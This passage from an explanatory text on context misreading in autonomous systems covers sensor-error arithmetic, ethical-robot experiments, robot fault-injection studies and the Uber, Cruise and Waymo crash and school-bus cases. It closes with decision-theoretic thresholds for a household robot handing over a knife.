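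Two cars use the same classifier, with the same accuracy. One starts at ten units of speed and must slow down at every step, so its chance of stopping is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The other is limited to one unit and can stop in a single step, so only the last label has to be right, and its chance of stopping is about 67%.

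This calculation draws a new label at each step, independently of earlier errors. If the classifier kept the same label throughout the approach, the fast car would presumably stop about 67% of the time too. A confusion matrix measured on separate photographs cannot show how long errors last, which the designer also needs to know.

Badithela and colleagues also tried classifiers with different balances of errors. Raising *recall*, the share of pedestrians that the classifier detects, made the car stop for more pedestrians but also for more objects and empty pavements. Raising *precision*, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct, had the opposite effect. Maximising either one was not enough to satisfy all the rules. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a related method that replaces the camera and its neural network with a random component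 built from confusion matrices. A model checker can then analyse the whole system without reasoning about pixels.

### Near the boundary

In the knife example, when the face suggests a child and the voice an adult, the robot's action changes at a face accuracy of about 94.1%. At 94.0% it hands over the knife, and expected harm is 4.97. At 94.2% it refuses, and expected harm is 1.21.

The robot's decision also depends on the share of requests that come from children. With the original classifiers, it starts to refuse on those conflicting readings when children make more than about 31% of the requests. If the robot uses the correct share, expected harm falls from 8.41 in a household where children make 30% of the requests to 3.17 in one where they make 31%.

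A robot that keeps re-evaluating its options can also cross a boundary several times during a single decision. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a well-known experiment that shows how badly this can go. One small wheeled robot had a consequence engine that simulated its possible moves, and other robots stood in for people. When only one stand-in headed for a virtual hole in the floor, the rescuer moved into its path and made it swerve away in every run.

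The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, from equal distances. Winfield's blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, although it had enough time to save one. Videos showed that it sometimes started towards one stand-in, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time.

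Bad sensing is an unlikely explanation. An external motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers programmed in the location of the hole. The rescuer used its own infrared sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles.

The way the robot selected its actions explains the failures better. Its consequence engine evaluated the options again every half second, with no memory of the previous choice. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes how the system gave each action a weighted score and chose the one with the highest. When two stand-ins were in almost equal danger, a slight change in position could make a different action score highest, even if only by a small margin. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, attributes the hesitation "in part" to this continuous re-evaluation and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". In a repeat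 of the experiment with humanoid robots, the rescuer switched targets in three of five trials.

Random variation helped the rescuer. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the rescuer detected danger to one stand-in and set off before it detected danger to the other. Winfield and colleagues credit this variation for the 19 runs in which the rescuer saved at least one stand-in.

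Re-evaluation was also useful because the engine wrongly predicted that the stand-ins would travel in perfectly straight lines, and frequent updates corrected the error as the rescuer approached. This made the rescuer reliable when there was one stand-in, but the same updates made it hesitate when there were two.

A rule for breaking ties might have prevented many of the failures, but the researchers left it out because they thought it should be based on ethics rather than engineering. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots settle an exact tie at random and then stick to their choice. Sticking to the choice is probably more useful than making it at random. A robot that switched only when the other option was clearly better would lose less time, but it would also be slower to correct a wrong initial choice.

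Sensor errors could make a kitchen robot hesitate in the same way. If the robot makes a new decision with every image, and its estimate of the probability that someone is a child moves between 49% and 51% as she turns her head, it may hold out the knife, pull it back and hold it out again. Someone reaching for the handle could then grab the blade.

### Injecting faults

In *fault injection*, engineers cause an error on purpose and record the robot's actions, which is faster than waiting for sensors to fail. To test the knife request, they could put a simulated child in front of the robot, replace the face classifier's output with "adult", and record whether the robot fetches the knife and hands it over. They would then repeat the run without the fault. If the robot hands over the knife only in the faulty run, the fault caused the handover.

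A useful test has to specify the fault precisely. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) specifies which variable to change, by how much, what triggers the change, and how long it lasts. For example, when the simulated car crosses a misleading patch on the road, the software alters the predicted curvature of its path by 3%. The study ran each combination of three fault types, two starting positions and six driving scenarios ten times, for a total of 360 runs. In the kitchen, duration would be especially important because a robot that filters its readings over time may ignore a false "adult" in one image but act on the same error if it lasts for two seconds.

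Some errors can be small or large, so testers also vary their size. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) presents a benchmark for robot arms with eleven kinds of change to the hardware set-up, such as twisting the fixed camera by 2 to 25 degrees. Its designers verified that each condition had been solved by either a controller given information about the fault or at least one of the tested models. Without this check, a robot could fail simply because the test was impossible.

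Other faults produce false reports of success. *BT-Agent* (2026) describes tests for a robot that uses behaviour trees. In some, the robot's pose is out of date or missing. In others, the software reports that the robot has arrived although its camera is pointing the wrong way. A behaviour tree that used this report would move on to the next action, much as it would after a false "adult" on its blackboard.

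In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on a simulated two-armed robot. The six tasks included passing a block from one gripper to the other and opening a microwave. They tested two models for controlling the robot with eight kinds of fault, affecting perception, instructions, surroundings, actions or timing. For each faulty run, they also made a control run, in which the intervention had no effect, and an exact replay.

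The robot broke at least one safety rule in 699 (44%) of the 1,600 faulty runs. In another 531, it encountered the intended hazard without breaking a rule, and in the remaining 370 it failed at its task without an observed safety violation. The control runs produced no false reports of a violation, and every replay matched the original.

The overall rate of 44% depends on which faults the researchers included. Making one gripper let go before the other was ready broke a rule in all 200 runs, which is unsurprising because the fault itself consists of dropping the object. Without those runs, the rate is 36%. Perception faults alone led to a broken rule in 85 of 200 runs (42.5%).

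In a separate comparison of ways to generate tests, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule in 281 of 1,661 valid runs with injected faults. A tester who recorded only whether the robot finished would have counted those runs as successes.

Failures can also differ greatly in their physical consequences. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. They disabled one camera at a time, either making the image black or repeating the last image from before the fault.

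When a model called π0.5 controlled a robot arm, a black image from the wrist camera at the start reduced task success from 95% to 21%, and a frozen image reduced it to zero. The frozen image also made the arm far more dangerous than the black image did. With the frozen image, the arm moved an object other than its target by more than two centimetres in 43% of episodes, compared with 5% with the black image. It made prolonged contact with a force above 100 newtons in 36% of episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one.

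A frozen image is an outdated reading, like the care robot's record of a daughter who has already left. The error can take time to show. For the first 20 steps after the wrist image froze, the arm's movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera, but by steps 50 to 79 they had almost no relation to the correct direction. A tester who stopped the run after 20 steps would have missed the problem.

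Suh and colleagues also tested a real arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black image from the fixed camera, and five with a frozen image from that camera. Either fault in the wrist camera made it fail every time. In two of the nine successful trials with the black image, the arm touched something other than its target. The researchers tried two repairs, one of which was to train the models on black images. These repairs raised task success in some conditions but increased unintended contact or disturbance in others.

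These studies show that sensor faults can cause harm even when a robot appears to succeed, but they mostly concern where things are and how the robot moves. Even the household fault injector from Nguyen and colleagues, which includes noise, drift, delay and dropout, applies its sensor noise to the robot's joint positions. None of the studies makes a robot mistake a child for an adult and records whether it then hands the child a knife.

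The 44% from Tian and colleagues also applies only when a fault has occurred, so it is not the rate at which robots break safety rules in ordinary tasks. To calculate expected harm, a designer must also know how often each fault occurs in real homes, which can't be learned by injecting faults.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its robot gives the knife to fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the children who ask. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the trials were independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

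*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

It therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If one child gets the knife, the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials with no second failure. The real arm succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, but by the same reasoning its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

Only requests from children count towards the 3,000. In a home where the robot gets three requests for a knife each day, one in five from a child, collecting 3,000 would take nearly 14 years. A thousand such homes could supply them in five days, but the manufacturer would then be testing an unproven robot on real children, so it would have to use a harmless dummy knife. The requests must also come from many different children, because 3,000 from the same 20 would mostly measure how the software performs on those 20. After a software update, the old trials may no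 longer apply.

Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, giving the knife to children would still contribute 0.2 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.02 to expected harm, slightly more than the original robot's refusals of adults contributed. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Testing two sensors separately is a shortcut that can underestimate how often both fail, because their errors may share a cause. Suppose the robot hands over the knife only when both sensors report an adult. Roughly a hundred failure-free trials of each sensor could show that it misses fewer than 1 child in 32. If the errors were independent, both sensors would miss fewer than about 1 child in 1,000. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors have a shared cause, the beta model puts the rate at which both fail at about 1 in 255, four times the target.

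Testing each condition separately takes even more trials. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in test results by giving each state of the system a range of possible detection rates instead of a single figure. To be 95% confident that all the ranges contain the true rates, the method needs higher confidence in each range, which for 20 states means 99.75%. If a household robot were tested in 20 combinations of age, lighting and noise, it would take about 6,000 failure-free trials per combination, or 120,000 in total, to show with 99.75% confidence in each that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

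Rare failures can be studied in far fewer simulated runs if the simulation produces dangerous perception errors much more often than they really occur and the results are corrected afterwards. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses this method and treats the perception system's output as the only source of chance, so once the software has decided whether there is an obstacle ahead, the braking follows automatically. If an error has a real probability of 1 in 1,000 but appears in half of the simulated runs, each run with the error counts as only 1/500 of a run. The correction depends on knowing the error's real probability, so for a child asking a robot for a knife, somebody still has to measure that probability with children.

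## Three driverless-car cases in which the context was misread

Driverless cars make their mistakes on public roads, whereas a household robot's mistake, such as handing a knife to the wrong person, may be known only to the family and the manufacturer. In the United States, two federal agencies look into driverless cars' mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes without assigning blame, and publishes its findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can investigate defects, and manufacturers file public reports with it when they recall a product.

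Cars also follow different rules in different contexts. A driver must stop for a school bus that is loading children, but not for one that is driving along. The three cases below show in unusual detail how a car can correctly detect a person or vehicle and still respond wrongly. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators chose cases in which something had gone wrong.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

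At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no marked crossing. A human operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

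| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | drives on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | drives on |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | drives on |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | drives on |
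| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | drives on |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | drives on |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

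The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, so a few of her earlier positions would have shown that she was heading for its lane, but the software kept losing them. Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, a vehicle or bicycle was usually predicted to continue along the next lane, and so to stay out of the car's way. Unlike a filter over time, Uber's design discarded the earlier evidence just when the label was in doubt.

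The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and she might have died even if it had. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal away from marked crossings, so it could predict that someone would cross only from their movement, and only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, although the company had good reason to expect them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported meeting people who crossed in the middle of the block. Its training course had operators practise for jaywalkers on a closed track, using motorised dummies.

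The delay in braking came from a separate design choice. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the second had passed, the car would only slow gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

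Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second suppression of braking began. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only a little over 30 mph, because the limits also made the braking build up gradually. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph, which could have made a great difference to the woman. But the car lost more time earlier, when the software predicted no collision for more than four seconds after the first detection and so did not brake.

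The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had switched it off during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggested a standard car with the system on might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

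The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show on it and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which the NTSB thought would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

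The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its inadequate supervision of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

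The software's error mattered even though the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator was the safeguard against such errors, and the crash happened because both failed. The NTSB described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and noted that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. An operator therefore becomes a less dependable safeguard against misread contexts as the software improves.

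Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car again and Volvo's braking system left on. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalking, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on the crash its engineers had most reason to study.

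### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The car misread the crash itself, whereas in the Tempe case the misreading came before the crash.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a separate technical analysis of the causes. Both excluded recommendations about safety engineering from their scope. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and reached conclusions more critical of the car than theirs.

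The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane first. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still there. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph.

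This first collision happened in view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi's own collision. The software had already predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether the two would collide. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, it stopped tracking her continuously and detected her only intermittently after that.

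The woman came off the Nissan and entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. According to the technical analysis, the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment. It issued the brake command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The software had classified the impact as a side collision. For that context, Cruise's policy was for the car to pull over and reach a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that a driverless vehicle seeks after a fault or a crash. Despite the name, this state may not have the lowest possible risk. Pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped the door, but here a person was under the car, so the right action was to stay put.

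The robotaxi remained stationary for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have dragged her up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier only because her body resisted the movement and made a front wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion.

Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. The technical analysis identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly, but argues that a driverless car must respond reasonably to other people's mistakes because it will encounter many of them.

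Koopman also points out that the car had evidence of the person underneath it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. The wheel spin was another clue. These facts come from Cruise's own technical analysis, so they do not depend on Koopman's opinion of the company.

It is harder to say how much of this evidence the car could have used. An investigator who knows what happened will recognise a pair of legs in an image much more easily than software that was not designed to look for them. The bodywork also blocked the lidar's view of her, and the software relied on its tracking from just before the impact to classify the collision. The engineers may be right on this narrower question.

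But the car could have stayed still without recognising the legs. It had braked because something was in the road ahead, and its software treated the unidentified object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. About two seconds later, it pulled away without establishing where the object had gone. According to the technical analysis, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The difficulty of predicting how a person will fall may excuse the first impact but not the dragging.

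Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that pressure to keep streets clear may have influenced the design, because stranded Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and drawn public criticism. His conjecture is plausible, but he worked from documents, one heavily redacted, and could not test the software.

Cruise initially classed the event as a minor collision. The next day, its first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the video Cruise showed to journalists ended at impact. By then more than 100 people at the company knew what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging at a meeting that day. Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to a poor internet connection and partly to nobody from Cruise raising the subject.

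The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and gave NHTSA a report that did mention the dragging. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

### Waymo in Austin, January 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was already in trouble over school buses when one of its cars made the mistake the NTSB has documented most closely. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to a letter from NHTSA, the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with a short filing,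 *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). Topka, an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

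In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

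The car correctly slowed or stopped for the bus. It then wrongly inferred a second context, that it was in the way, and gave the rule about obstruction priority over the duty to remain stationary. Waymo's fix prevents this override, and the company finished installing it in every affected car on 17 November. At the time of the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

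The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident that happened eight weeks after that date. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The morning was clear and dry, so darkness and rain did not contribute.

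An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to *remote assistance*, the service through which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. Another vehicle passed before a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

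The failure was the remote worker's wrong answer. The car had first acted correctly and sent the right question, and it then did what would have been right if the answer had been true. In the recall defect, by contrast, the car drove on because of its own inference about blocking the bus. Changing the priority between two rules would not, by itself, prevent a car from acting on a wrong answer.

The preliminary report does not explain the worker's answer. The worker may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or made a mistake, and each would call for a different remedy. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

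### Is Waymo better than human drivers?

Five other vehicles broke the same law at the same bus stop that morning, which seems to support Waymo's main defence. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT in December that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In January, he told CBS News that the cars' safety performance around them was "superior to human drivers" and that drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 such violations a year.

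Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires knowing what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. By January, Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen violations in Austin over roughly half a school year. Human drivers would have committed about 5,000 in the same period if they had continued at the old rate. In that case, Waymo's cars would have had the lower rate only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Peña credited the school district with reducing violations by human drivers, and any such reduction would raise the share Waymo needed to have the lower rate. Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, but this does not give its share in Austin.

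The six vehicles on East Oltorf Street can't answer the question either. Investigators examined that stop because a Waymo had driven past the bus, so it is a poor sample for estimating how often Waymo's cars do this.

Waymo has stronger evidence that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim of overall safety. The cars could still be worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, because these stops make up so little of their driving that they would hardly affect the average.

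### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the software update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The total is withheld from the published filing. The query is not yet a finding that the remedy failed.

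A majority of incidents after the update could have several explanations. If Waymo's cars met many more school buses after the update than before it, the rate per encounter might have fallen even as the count rose. The defect had existed for only about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. The later incidents may also have different causes, including wrong answers from remote workers. Without the total number of incidents or the number of encounters, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which explanations are correct.

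According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is a good sign, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without receiving a citation. The first known case of the recalled defect, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to one, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

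Two other cases suggest that the difficulty extends beyond stop arms. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. In the filing that opened a separate investigation, NHTSA noted that it happened during drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A driver has to infer from these clues that children may run into the road, whereas a bus's extended stop arms show directly that traffic must stop.

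In June, Waymo decided on another recall, over construction zones on freeways. It told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. In the second fault, as in the school-bus recall, the car applied a reasonable rule when another one mattered more.

### Comparing the broken links

In all three cases, the car carried out an action that suited the context it had inferred.

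| Case | True context | Inferred context | Action | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | a person is crossing the road | an object is stationary or moving along the next lane | drives on | the software discards earlier positions when the label changes |
| Cruise | a person is under the car | the car has had a side collision | pulls over | the software misclassifies the impact |
| Waymo, 12 January | a school bus is loading children | there is no school bus with active signals | drives past | a remote worker gives a wrong answer |

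More sensors would probably have helped little in any of the three cases. Uber's car had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Cruise's camera recorded the trapped pedestrian's legs. Waymo's car stopped for the bus before sending a question about it. A better memory for people recently nearby might have helped Uber's and Cruise's cars, since each lost track of someone it had already detected, but it would not have corrected the wrong answer that Waymo's car received from Michigan.

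The cars also had very different amounts of time to act. Uber's car had a few seconds to brake. Cruise's car had already stopped and could have waited for the remote staff, who were about to connect. Waymo's car did wait, but the person who responded gave it the wrong answer.

Designers had often added the rules that caused trouble to prevent a smaller problem. Uber suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, Cruise's car pulled over to clear the lane, and the software in Waymo's first school-bus recall moved cars out of the way of buses. (The cause of the January incident is still undetermined.) Each rule probably worked well on most days, so designers could easily have overlooked how much harm it could do when the car misread the context.

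## Choosing an action while the context is in doubt

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Frank Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint but will not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. She should clearly prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

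Suppose the remaining symptoms have a harm of 1 and death has a harm of 1,000. Drug A then has an expected harm of about 1, while B and C have 500 each. But whichever of B and C is the cure would be a better choice than A. A doctor who first decided which state was more likely, and then chose the best drug for that state, would therefore never prescribe A. Most of the robots described so far likewise pick one context and look up the action for it, so they would miss any action that is second best in every context.

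In Jackson's case, the best action given the facts is for Jill to prescribe the cure, but the right action given her evidence is to prescribe drug A. Jackson prefers to judge actions by the evidence because people have to act on "what is available to us at the time" (quoted in Heydari Fard, 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). His rule is to maximise expected moral utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

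Suppose the household robot's face and voice classifiers both report an adult, and the robot hands the knife to a six-year-old. This was wrong given the facts, but it may have been right given the evidence, because two "adult" reports leave only a 0.7% chance that the person is a child. Judging robots by outcomes alone would also excuse one that gave knives to every child for a week if nobody happened to get cut.

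A robot's decision is better judged by the probabilities supported by the evidence that the robot has and that its makers could reasonably have collected than by the probabilities it actually holds. Jackson's account, as Heydari Fard explains it, uses the probabilities the agent actually holds, whether or not it ought to hold them. That is too lenient for a robot, whose probabilities depend on error rates supplied by its manufacturer. If the manufacturer never tested the two classifiers on the same people, the robot might calculate 0.7% when the true figure is 2.7%. The robot's arithmetic would be correct, but the manufacturer could have discovered the problem. Under the stricter standard, an accident is a reason to check the error rates. If they are accurate, the decision may have been right, though the family may still deserve compensation.

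Heydari Fard objects that a decision can be rational in Jackson's sense and still be blameworthy. In her example, somebody steals Jill's watch at work, and national crime figures lead Jill to suspect the one African American in the room. National figures are poor evidence about six people in an office, so this may just be bad reasoning. But a similar problem can arise when the statistics are good. If age software overestimates the ages of girls from East Africa, a designer could require a higher estimated age for that group. This would keep knives from more of the girls, but young women from the region would have to prove their age more often. A calculation that counts only injuries and refusals would leave out the unfairness of treating these women differently.

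### A threshold for the knife

In the harm table, giving a child the knife has a harm of 100 and refusing an adult has a harm of 1. If *p* is the probability that the person is a child, handing over the knife has an expected harm of 100*p* and refusing has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The robot should therefore hand it over only if

100*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/101

This is slightly less than 1%. The original robot acted on the most probable context, so it handed over the knife whenever *p* was below 50%. Under the new rule, it hands over the knife only after two "adult" reports.

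| Policy | Children given the knife, of 200 | Adults refused, of 800 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| act on the most probable context | 56 | 16 | 5.62 |
| hand over only if *p* is below 1/101 | 4 | 224 | 0.62 |
| always refuse | 0 | 800 | 0.80 |
| hand over only if *p* is below 1/101, but the voice classifier repeats the face classifier | 20 | 80 | 2.08 |

The new rule reduces expected harm from 5.62 to 0.62 without any change to the sensors. Improving the face classifier to 95% accuracy under the old rule reduced it only to 1.04. In a home with three requests a day, a child would get the knife about once every twelve weeks instead of once every six days. However, the robot would refuse 28% of adults, or about two people every three days.

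The new rule is only slightly better than always refusing, and its advantage depends on the sensors making independent errors. In the last row, the voice classifier only repeats what the face classifier reports, but the robot treats the two reports as independent. It still calculates a 0.7% chance of a child after two "adult" reports, so it gives the knife to 20 children. Expected harm is 2.08, compared with 0.80 if it refused everyone. If the calculation accounted for the repetition, the chance would be 2.7% and the robot would always refuse.

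Even if the dependence were much weaker, the robot could do better to ignore its sensors and refuse. This would be the case if both classifiers mistook six of the 200 children for adults instead of four, which would make expected harm 0.82.

### Safety margins

Age checks allow for doubt with a simpler rule. British shops, for example, ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Hanaoka and colleagues call the general form of this rule Challenge-T, where *T* is the threshold age.

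Hanaoka and colleagues calculated how well four values of *T* would work with a legal age of 18. They averaged the share of minors accepted at each age from 13 to 17, giving less weight to the youngest. The table shows their results for Regula's program. The last column applies the harm values from the knife example, with minors making one in five requests and a further check counted as a refusal.

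| *T* | Minors accepted | Adults sent for a check | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 0.16 |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 0.17 |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.22 |

Raising the threshold from 22 to 25 keeps out most of the minors who would have passed. Raising it further keeps out few additional minors and inconveniences many more adults. With these harm values, 25 is narrowly the best of the four, but the 0.3% has a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to make 28 better.

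The same threshold gives very different protection with different software. A program from Viante accepted 12.8% of minors at a threshold of 25. Matching Regula's 0.3% required a threshold of 31, which sent 18.8% of adults for a check, compared with Regula's 12.6%. A household that replaces its robot's age software should therefore reset the threshold. A margin is less useful against very large errors. The program inbut-000 still accepted 2.6% of minors at a threshold of 31.

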